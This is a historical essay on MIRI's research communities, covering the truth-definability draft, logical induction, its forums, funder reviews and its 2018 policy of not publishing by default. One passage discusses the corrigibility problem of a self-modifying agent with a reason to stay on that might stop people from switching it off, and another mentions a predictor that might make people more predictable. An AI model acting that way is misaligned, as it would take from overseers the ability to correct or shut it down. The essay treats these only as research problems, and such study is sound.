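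A reader later questioned the proof, which relies on Kakutani's theorem. The theorem requires certain sets to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The reader constructed an example to show that a set the draft called convex was not. But the example used a single assignment as both the describing one and the described one, while the theorem keeps the described assignment fixed and varies the describing one. Mixtures cause no difficulty in that case, so the example doesn't seem to damage the result, though the draft may have needed clearer wording.

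Commenters in the thread also made mistakes that other readers had to correct. One suggested giving a probability of ½ to every statement that the axioms leave undecided. Another replied with three undecided statements about set theory, at most one of which can be true. Under the proposal, their probabilities would add up to 1.5.

Not all the comments are dated, but most of the serious objections seem to have come within about two weeks. Drescher's was online by 6 April, and by 26 April there was a separate LessWrong post on whether a form of Löb's theorem still applied to probabilistic systems. Public checking worked better here than it had for updateless decision theory, whose fault Dai had to find himself after six months. Readers can test each step of a written proof, whereas Dai's first post had left its most important component undefined. One commenter had already sent the same points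 privately to Bárász and Christiano, so public discussion wasn't the only source of corrections.

Some errors took longer to find. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a later LessWrong post almost certainly by Soares, explained the draft for people who knew the subject but found the argument too brief, and suggested edits. In the comments, readers worked out how to rewrite one of the conditions that define a coherent assignment of probabilities so that the conditions were together sufficient.

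### Why MIRI chose these problems

In October 2013, when both results were public, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei met with MIRI to question its strategy. Yudkowsky told them that the difficulty with Löb's theorem was not a big obstacle to building an AI, since it might have a simple solution or never arise in a real system. He said it was valuable because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on, which was rare among the problems he cared about.

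Steinhardt had attended the April workshop and heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle was not a big one. He had always taken this to mean that researchers would have to overcome a small obstacle, not that there might be no obstacle at all. If a participant could misunderstand the choice of problem this badly, people who knew only the published drafts had little chance of understanding it.

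The workshops' format influenced what people worked on, because a visitor with a week to spare needs a problem that someone has already stated precisely. Yudkowsky said he had to do most of the work on a problem before he could hand it to anyone else, and estimated that stating the Löb problem had been about half the work of solving it. Amodei thought this was unnecessary because academics would supply the mathematics themselves if MIRI explained in ordinary English what it wanted and why. Yudkowsky thought people who could do so were too rare to rely on.

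Yudkowsky asked for an agent that can modify itself but will not stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that halts whenever it reads a 1 at a certain place in its input. Yudkowsky replied that this had nothing to do with agency. He wanted an agent that had a reason to stay switched on, such as one trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks, but would still let people switch it off. After several attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but thought researchers would have to solve several others first. He was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn what people want.

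Muehlhauser preferred technical work partly because it attracted talent and academic attention. He also expected to learn things about strategy from it that nobody could learn by thinking about strategy alone, such as how many of the designs that come close to a friendly AI would be worse than an AI that ignored human interests.

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be trying to build its own Friendly AI or producing public goods, meaning research that anyone could use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of making another project's AI safe by handing over results shortly before it was finished. He thought the safe system could come from outside MIRI, but only from people who had worked with extreme care from the beginning. He wanted to gather people to do research rather than to influence other projects.

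Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a large, decentralised field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could imagine how everyone could learn to build a friendly AI without somebody having learned, five years earlier, to build an unfriendly one. He estimated that about 10% of the work was giving the AI the right goals and 90% was building the rest of it to an unusually high standard. Anyone could use most of that 90% to build an AI with other goals. Everyone present wanted academics to help. Muehlhauser said the real disagreement was over how much of the work was safe to do in public.

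Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about who would find the mistakes. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who proposed designs for friendly AI hardly ever asked, as a computer security expert would, how their designs could fail. He did not expect academics to be any better. Karnofsky answered that a field can be good at criticism even if its members are not, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticise each other's theories. Steinhardt added that his own adviser regularly shouted at him for not criticising his ideas enough. The history of the truth draft favours Karnofsky. The people who wrote it had spent a week attacking their own idea, but a stranger was the one who noticed that the theorem they had written down was trivial.

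MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript and a summary about eleven weeks after the meeting. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary, Yudkowsky replaced the descriptions of his own views, and Muehlhauser removed a couple of points whose wording the participants could not agree on.

Steinhardt returned to the subject with Muehlhauser in January 2014. In notes that MIRI (2014) published, he said that differences in culture and communication were a bigger barrier between MIRI and other researchers than any difficulty in the ideas. He would have introduced the ideas by pointing out that people increasingly depend on autonomous systems and that badly engineered ones cause harm. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar introduction, but it had not excited some people.

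### From reader to staff

Fallenstein first posted publicly about the Löb problem, then was invited to MIRI's April 2013 workshop, attended three more that year, and received a job offer in the spring of 2014. In the October conversation, Yudkowsky used Fallenstein as an example of someone who might be learning to do the work, after many weeks of trying ideas and finding out why they failed. He said he would believe that other people had this ability when he saw it. The workshops gave him a chance to observe it directly, which comments on a website might not have done.

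Soares took much less time. After studying MIRI's recommended courses, he attended his first workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job within months.

LaVictoire took longer to join MIRI. He was at the University of Wisconsin when he attended the April 2013 workshop, and had moved to a technology company by September. He joined MIRI's staff in March 2015, about three years after his posts on decision theory. Demski criticised the truth draft in March 2013 and attended the July workshop less than four months later, but MIRI did not list him as staff at a workshop until 2017. MIRI could also recruit through other websites. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, discussed the draft on Google+ and on his blog, and attended the December workshop, but did not join MIRI.

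Apart from Yudkowsky, 34 people attended at least one of the seven workshops. MIRI's later lists show six of them as staff: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Demski, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. These six include four of the 14 people who attended more than once and two of the 20 who attended only once. Repeated attendance may have prepared people for the job, but MIRI also chose whom to invite back, and presumably invited people it was already thinking of hiring.

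## Forums anyone could read and few could write on, 2014 onwards

In November 2014, six months after the last of MIRI's early workshops, Fallenstein opened a research forum that anyone could read but only invited people could write on. It replaced the private decision theory list, and the forum's first members were veterans of that list. In the opening post, *Welcome!*, Fallenstein thanked Slepnev for the "initial impetus". Slepnev had publicly questioned the list's small membership in 2011.

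### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

MIRI had results it had not finished writing up. Fallenstein said the main difficulty was the background rather than the mathematics. Outsiders needed so much background to see why a result mattered that the result made a poor stand-alone report, but a post for readers who already had the background could leave it out. Fallenstein planned to cover four such topics within two weeks. One was a version of AIXI that can reason about a world containing other agents as powerful as itself. Another was an idea for a machine that predicts events without a reason to make people more predictable.

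As a further reason, one of the forum's organisers said on LessWrong that academics they had sent to the site to read about decision theory had wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Kosoy had made a similar complaint about LessWrong that May.

MIRI opened the forum to outside contributors in March 2015. LaVictoire (2015), in *Welcome, new contributors!*, said MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join directly. Outsiders could not post directly, but anyone with a Facebook account could submit a link to something they had written elsewhere. At first only members could see the link. Once one member "liked" it, members could reply, and a second like made it public. People who submitted good work could expect an invitation to join. The organisers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer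 site for research mathematicians.

MIRI described the forum in its launch notice as having been "privately active for several months", presumably because few people had heard of it. The notice listed eight posts by six authors, at least five of whom had attended MIRI's workshops. At that stage the forum mostly let outsiders read discussions among people who already knew one another.

The organisers also restricted the subject matter. A draft of the rules excluded anything nobody could yet model mathematically. A reader objected that making a vague idea precise is part of the research, and that the rule might encourage people to add mathematics for show. The organisers changed the rule to exclude "non-technical philosophizing" instead.

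The forum excluded posts on general advances in AI and machine learning, and this rule lost it at least one potential contributor, who argued that theory and practice usually develop together. This reader suggested starting with the recommendation systems that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. He or she also expected human-level AI within 10 to 15 years and doubted that a theory of idealised agents would be ready by then. Someone working with MIRI replied that a small system for learning people's values would be on topic, but that it helped to solve the problem first for a computer with unlimited computing power. The rules kept the forum coherent but turned away people likely to question its choice of problems.

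### What logical induction does

The best-known result to come out of the forum's discussions was logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Dai's 2009 decision theory needed something like this but did not supply it.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about facts that follow from arithmetic, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explained with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so in logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. In probability theory, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

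Garrabrant and his co-authors replaced this demand with a weaker one, which they described as a stock market:

1. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices. If it gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell that share for 50 cents.
3. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems and the reasoner adjusts its prices.
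4. The traders are all the strategies that a program can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
5. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner prices a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7 at 50 cents, for every n. A trader can sell it one share for each digit. About one in ten of these shares will cost the trader $1, so the trader gains an average of 50 − 10 = 40 cents a share, and its profits grow without limit. At a price of 10 cents, the trader would gain nothing on average. A logical inductor must therefore end up setting the price at about 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

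The market can also price statements about itself, such as "the price of this statement on day n is below 50 cents". If the price were well below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were well above, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling, so the price has to settle very close to 50 cents. The participants in MIRI's first workshop had spent a week on a similar difficulty.

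The paper builds a logical inductor using the fact that, for any one trader, there are prices at which it does not trade. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader has nothing to gain. A computer could run the algorithm in principle, but far too slowly to be useful.

The paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted in a good mathematical reasoner. Its algorithm was designed to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten more of the properties follow. It does not become certain of a true general statement as confirming examples accumulate, which was the property studied at the July 2013 workshop. Will Sawin and Demski had shown in 2013 that no computable method can combine that property with a few other modest requirements. The algorithm also does not choose which questions to spend time on. Most of its guarantees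 hold only in the very long run, and the paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### From the forum to the paper

Scott Garrabrant, the paper's first author, had published earlier attempts on the forum, including failures. On 22 June 2015, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, he chose to describe an approach that had not worked because he found its failure "surprising and insightful". A month later he gave an example where it goes wrong. Neither post has any comments. When Fallenstein opened the forum, a reader had warned that mathematical discussions move slowly because people need time to digest the proofs, and that silence should not discourage authors.

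Other posts did get answers. Garrabrant's *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, posted on 2 September 2015, drew five comments. Charlie Steiner suggested dropping one of its conditions, and Garrabrant replied that this worked for a finite set of axioms but not for an infinite one.

The most productive exchange began with *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*, in which Garrabrant reduced his problem to a puzzle that needed almost no background. A forecaster gives probabilities for a long series of zeros and ones but learns the answers only much later, like a mathematician who must guess at many statements before anyone proves the first. Garrabrant conjectured that every forecaster would, on some series, do far worse than someone who always said 1/3 or someone who always said 2/3.

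János Kramár disproved this in the comments. His forecaster begins by giving a probability slightly above 1/3 for every answer in a very long batch. If fewer than 2/5 of the answers are ones, it does much better than a person who always predicts 2/3. If more are ones, it gains on a person who always predicts 1/3. It repeats such batches until it is ahead of the person who predicts 2/3, then does the same with the roles reversed, so it never falls hopelessly behind either.

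A reader could not follow the step showing that the gain grows by a tenth each time. Garrabrant supplied the missing algebra, and the reader posted a fuller explanation for others. Garrabrant had apparently already considered a very similar method and rejected it without checking carefully. The thread also included an argument that his broader suspicion was right because no forecaster can always keep up with two advisers whose forecasts change over time.

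In *Another Concise Open Problem*, Garrabrant credited Kramár and posed a new question. He said he had an algorithm for a slightly different version but had not posted it, and he offered to explain it to anyone who wanted to work on the problem. Even on this forum, readers could see only the work that members had written up.

| Date | Step | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2015 | A failed approach and an example of its failure | Anyone |
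| September 2015 | A proof that certain conditions conflict | Anyone |
| April 2016 | Two papers on separate parts of the problem | Anyone |
| 2016, before September | Logical induction | MIRI and two reviewers for a funder, at least |
| September 2016 | The full paper | Anyone |

A defender of MIRI's work later said that the two April papers took approaches that were hard to reconcile, and that separating them was one of the key insights behind logical induction. The logical induction result was private only briefly by this field's standards. Open Philanthropy, a large funder then deciding how much to give MIRI, dated the unpublished result to 2016, so outsiders waited less than nine months for the paper, compared with nearly 32 months for the idea of UDT2.

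Readers went on testing the theory after its release. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* showed that it isn't. The counterexample uses statements of the form "the first inductor's price for this statement is below 50 cents". The first inductor's price for each is about 50 cents. The second is designed to withstand more powerful traders, who have time to calculate the first one's prices, so its prices are close to $1 for the true statements and close to nothing for the false ones. The average is therefore about 75 cents for a true statement and 25 cents for a false one. A trader can use these prices to tell the true statements from the false ones and make about 25 cents a share. Eisenstat also argued against a different conjecture of Garrabrant's, in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture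 on proof length and logical counterfactuals*.

### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. It commissioned reports from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and consulted four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah. Daniel Dewey, one of its staff, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

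Logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive result, was one of the five. MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the funder was commissioning reviews, so the outside experts judged MIRI without seeing it. Only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and wrote reviews of it.

On the whole, reviewers found the other work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant for the coming year. Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to fund four to six more researchers.

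The paper that most impressed the reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who programmed a proof-checking system to reason about its own proofs. An outside expert called the paper exceptionally well written and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tested the method on an actual self-updating program. One of the internal reviewers also found the work impressive, but doubted that the problem would arise, because future AI systems would probably rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

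Open Philanthropy published a reply in which a MIRI researcher agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher expected any general AI to face questions it lacked the time to settle by deduction, and still thought logic was a good way to study such questions.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than there was time for. This is plausible, since its researchers had set up a forum because the background took so long to explain. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. A defender of MIRI later said that its researchers had not talked much with Steinhardt, Amodei or Olah about the reasoning behind MIRI's agenda.

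A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had given logical induction a "very positive" review. The funder had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as enthusiastic. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made other grants in the area.

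A finished paper seems to have persuaded a reader whom forum posts had not reached. But this was only one anonymous reader, already interested in AI safety, and the paper was probably better than MIRI's earlier work as well as easier to assess. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also gave a much shorter version of the result.

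### The Alignment Forum

By 2018 the forum's software was hard to maintain and its scope looked narrow. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold (2018) said that agent foundations was only one approach to AI alignment, and that people working on different approaches needed to talk to each other. The LessWrong team built a replacement using its own site's code. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the trial version opened on 10 July 2018 and the finished site on 29 October.

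Arnold called the new site a "semi-private forum", but its posts were easier to reply to than those on the old site. Every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. The Alignment Forum itself shows only members' comments and LessWrong comments that an authorized person has promoted. The two sites keep separate scores for each contributor, so members can tell what other researchers think of a post.

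Some LessWrong users disliked the distinction. One objected to marking the approved people so visibly and asked the site to at least "hide our lack of worth from us". The new site was also worse for mathematics at first. One researcher who was used to the old forum found that editing a copied formula also changed the original, and that the change did not show until the post was saved.

In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) named helping newcomers start technical research as one of the forum's main aims. The team thought it might have built a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but that a forum could review work faster and more thoroughly. It invited 50 to 100 members from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, universities and elsewhere. In a survey, 34 people who had joined the trial rated their interest in reading theoretical research at 4.4 out of 5 and machine learning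 research at 4.2.

By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a page of answers for newcomers. There were still only 50 to 100 full members, so most contributors had probably got in because somebody promoted their work. Professional alignment researchers do not automatically qualify for membership, partly because members can promote other people's posts.

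Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly to the AI Alignment Forum, which promises a decision within three days. In the meantime, anyone can read and discuss the post on LessWrong. A rejected author loses some attention and prestige, but people can still read the work.

The forum's advice could also mislead newcomers. In late 2021, one followed the reading list literally and began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it came first. They found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to appreciate it, and they didn't realise how much else there was to read.

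### Why some researchers stayed away

In a 2019 LessWrong thread, Rohin Shah said that the effort of writing comments was one of the things that discouraged him from taking part in the forum. He and another researcher had been arguing publicly about how to limit an AI's side effects when they switched to private messages. Shah estimated that they reached the same level of understanding about five times faster than they would have in long comments.

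When asked what produced the gain, Shah said it was mainly the quick replies. He said privacy and the short message format helped somewhat, because he could state things without justifying them and explain only the points on which they disagreed, while the absence of other people made no difference. If he was right, much of a closed venue's speed comes from live conversation, which researchers could in principle have in public, though the fivefold figure is one participant's guess about one conversation.

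Dai wanted LessWrong to support such chats, but pointed out that people seldom post the transcripts. Others then can't follow the argument, ask questions, learn how to hold such a discussion or notice a mistake both participants are making. Shah agreed that his chat would have been a terrible introduction for a newcomer, and doubted he would understand it himself two months later. He had posted a summary, which gives readers the conclusion but less chance to check how he reached it.

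Shah's other complaint was that one outlook dominated the forum. He hesitated to call it MIRI's, but described it as a focus on extremely intelligent systems with explicit goals, a preference for exact solutions over ones that tolerate errors, and a demand that every idea connect step by step to a complete solution. He thought the last 20 or so posts all came from this outlook, apart from newsletters and a retrospective. In his own series on how AI might learn human values, the chapters giving his actual view received fewer votes than those he wrote to lead sceptical readers towards it.

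He expected that many critical comments from such readers would be of little use to him, but that he would feel obliged to answer them. He already discussed his work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, with people who understood it. Dai replied that he would like to hear those discussions, and that they would also help students and independent researchers. The forum's founders had wanted to bring different approaches together and had invited the right mix of people, but they inherited an audience and a voting system from a site where one approach was already popular.

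### Forum discussion or peer review

In 2017 Dai had argued that online discussion filters research better than pre-publication peer review. Academics had told him that without reviewers they would be overwhelmed by cranks' work and already refuted ideas. Dai answered that on a site like LessWrong he could judge posts in his own specialty directly and use votes and comments to find good work in other fields. Every specialist can see every post, so it takes only one to notice a promising idea. Commenters also have a reason to be careful because their comments are public.

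One academic disagreed about the effort involved, and said he had given up doing this on LessWrong. Another participant had published an article that improved greatly after two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. Each reviewer had to write a couple of pages answering set questions. If the author had just put the article online, the same two people might have ignored it. Garrabrant's posts from the summer of 2015 show that even friendly experts can ignore work posted online. Kramár's answer shows that open review works well when the problem is short and somebody finds it interesting.

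A third objection concerned status. One well-known LessWrong contributor said that he wrote good posts only when people rewarded him with attention, and found silence very discouraging. Academic publications offer another reward, but Dai worried that if the community valued them, people would start writing papers for the sake of having them, as many academics do. He also thought that online discussion worked partly because no money depended on it, and that a mailing list would become political if funders used it to award grants. He proposed keeping several kinds of institution, so that they would not all have the same blind spots.

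In early 2026 a group led by Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal that would combine features of both systems. The journal will first cover foundational alignment research, including the theory of agents, which they think machine learning conferences serve badly. They plan to pay reviewers and publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper, explaining who it is for, what it adds and where readers should be cautious. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, far sooner than the journals Muehlhauser complained about in 2011. They also plan to use language models to find checkable errors and suggest reviewers. Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, is on the advisory board.

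On LessWrong, one reader asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, but admitted that it would be especially hard to review. Riedel and MacKinlay's team replied that they could review a field well only with a good editor for it, and that a new journal could suffer if its standards seemed even slightly lax. They asked for examples of suitable papers, and the reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. Another reader proposed that authors pay a deposit, which reviewers would keep if they rejected the submission as machine-written rubbish.

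### Machine-written submissions

That proposal addressed a problem LessWrong's moderators already had. In the summer of 2025, one of them reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about how a chatbot had become conscious while talking to them. A colleague's figures suggested about eight a day, up from less than one. A reader asked several chatbots where to publish such material, and each recommended LessWrong.

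Eight months later the moderators were seeing fewer of these accounts and more reports of experiments on language models, written with a chatbot's help and full of plausible technical terms. The moderators disagreed about whether some of these authors were doing real research, although Dai had said in 2017 that cranks are easy to spot. The moderators planned to add a labelled block for AI-written text to the site's editor, and expected most posts made up entirely of such blocks to fall below their standards.

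One commenter doubted that authorship was the right test and posted a chatbot's condensed version of their own argument, which they thought was better than the original. Other readers found the original more informative. After rereading both, the commenter agreed and said the chatbot's version had looked good enough at first glance that they had forgotten to check it properly.

Another reader suggested a separate channel with lower standards for students, who learn from criticism more often than people who send machine-written posts. For now, the same team screens newcomers' work for both sites. LessWrong publishes the posts its moderators reject.

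## MIRI's policy of not publishing by default, 2018 to 2020

On 22 November 2018, less than a month after the finished Alignment Forum opened, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private, a policy Soares (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to improve safety in some specific way.

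MIRI had held results back before. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, one of its board members, who said MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory. Those were decisions about particular results, but under the new policy a result stayed private even if nobody had found anything wrong with publishing it.

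### The research MIRI wanted to protect

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations, based on separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The result can work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a new foundation for AI, as widely useful as gradient descent but easier to understand and direct. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares said the new methods would not be used to sort pictures of cats any time soon, and gave no technical details.

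He described the purpose of this work, and of agent foundations, as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, he said that at ten he had been confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he had learned the concepts that clear this up, though he was not as good a mathematician as the people who invented them. He thought people were still confused in this way when they used words like "optimization" about advanced AI.

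### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares was in a hurry because he thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many of his colleagues found the recent pace of machine learning alarming. Explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that they gained much from it, since people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the reasons for the work. He compared MIRI's current ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's observations in a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations instead of reading the notes.

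The comparison also supports publishing by default. As Soares noted, Maxwell worked out his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had shown his notes only to colleagues in his laboratory, one of them would have had to work out the equations instead.

Soares also worried that MIRI's insights might help people build dangerous AI, as Dai had argued in 2012. He thought a successful theory might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This method keeps track of errors but doesn't make any calculation faster, so a safety theory of this kind would be harmless and MIRI should spread it widely. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard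 to predict which kind an insight would be, since its consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

He conceded that this danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence anyone. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

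The policy was also meant to keep the fear of publishing from limiting researchers' own thinking. Soares said that he and others tended to shy away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a long bureaucratic process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions there. These reports are weak evidence because they are the participants' own impressions, and a retreat also removes distractions. MIRI later acknowledged that much of the energy of such retreats presumably comes from their novelty and short length.

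Privacy also let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to give it to the public, to another closed group or to nobody. Soares said it had helped to discuss fears about an idea only after colleagues had heard it, even when the fears turned out to be silly.

Two of these reasons are in tension. If MIRI's ideas were too confused for sympathetic researchers to use, careless ones would have had trouble too. Soares's position makes sense only if an idea can be useless today and dangerous in ten years. That is possible, but it is a reason to delay almost any basic research, and he gave no test for when the delay should end.

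### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed the ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to learn which of them it worked well with.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- Visitors and outside researchers would be less able to give useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
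- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

He planned to work hard on the recruitment problem, was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, and expected MIRI to face the remaining drawbacks in full. He also recognised that the longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and many other people were doing outreach. On balance, he expected a "significant net speed-up".

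After the change, people who had followed the earlier work had to wait longer for at least one result. Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the problem MIRI's first workshop worked on in 2012, which was how a system can trust its successors. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't spending much time on papers. MIRI was still calling it forthcoming in 2019, whereas the first workshop's draft had reached outside readers within months.

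### How outsiders responded

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent group of its kind to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told the site that the step was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, and Clark said it was still in the early stages of working out how.

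On LessWrong, one supporter thought the policy was very bad for building a research field but sensible for an organisation that wanted only to make progress. Another commenter said people who study biological threats face a similar problem, because they can't discuss some defences without drawing attention to the weaknesses.

One reader, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI's effects, understood the policy but expected to be frustrated at duplicating MIRI's insights. Another pointed out that future researchers learn a field by reading, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since the most dedicated readers would study them however badly written they were.

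One reader who tried to assess the new research had to guess what it was. They imagined a system made of small, reusable parts that a person could understand one at a time. They doubted that anyone would understand the whole system once it had learned to recognise cats, and said they weren't sure what designing for transparency meant at this stage. Nobody outside MIRI could tell whether this was a serious objection to MIRI's plan or no objection at all.

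### Recruitment and money

In late 2017, MIRI set a target of hiring ten new research staff by the end of 2019. In its review of 2018, it reported that it had hired three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. It thought six to eight was the most likely total, though nine or ten still seemed possible. In its December 2020 update, MIRI gave no final figure and reported that some staff were leaving.

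MIRI relied heavily on personal contact to recruit. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely linked organisation that teaches reasoning skills. One participant joined the staff that year, four took internships and about ten more had good prospects of joining. In November 2019, Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, and promised candid answers that his colleagues would not check first. Candidates could learn what MIRI's staff were like through workshops and conversations, but they still had to decide whether to join without seeing much of the research.

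The shortfall is not good evidence against secrecy, because MIRI set the target before it announced the policy and had made only three of the hires by the time of its review. Competition for programmers would be enough to explain the shortfall. Interest in the field was also growing. The summer programme that MIRI ran with CFAR in 2018 drew more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before.

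MIRI's income rose between 2018 and 2020, but a larger share of it came from Open Philanthropy. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. By late December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Support from everyone else had fallen from about $3.7 million to about $2 million. This fall fits Soares's prediction that donors would find private work harder to judge, but there are other explanations. One person had given $1.02 million in 2018, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020.

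### What happened to the private research

In December 2019 MIRI reported that the new research was progressing steadily but that its concrete results were disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement from Soares that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The work had also gone too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

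Some of the project's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved on to new experiments. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. MIRI's leaders were no more optimistic about other people's approaches to alignment and had no replacement plan.

The pandemic may have brought forward the decision to move away from the 2017 research. Many of the researchers moved to rural areas in March 2020 and lived and worked together in small groups. MIRI found that they noticed sooner when something wasn't working and changed direction more often, and it called this decision the biggest such change. If the new arrangement did bring the decision forward, the closed team could have found out earlier that it was failing by organising its work differently, without publishing anything.

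MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main priorities and began to argue for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had lost much of its remaining hope that technical research would succeed in time, while the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In 2018, by contrast, Soares had said that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone. The announcement of the change included a dissent from a staff member who thought MIRI was still best at research.

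### What MIRI still published

MIRI continued to release some of its theoretical work. Its largest public project in 2018 was *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated account of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Garrabrant predicted how much progress there would be in each area of this research that year, and later graded the published results. A grade of 1 meant limited progress, 2 meant weak to modest and 3 meant modest.

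| Area | Predicted | Achieved in public work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How to trust successors and other delegates | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop an agent's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

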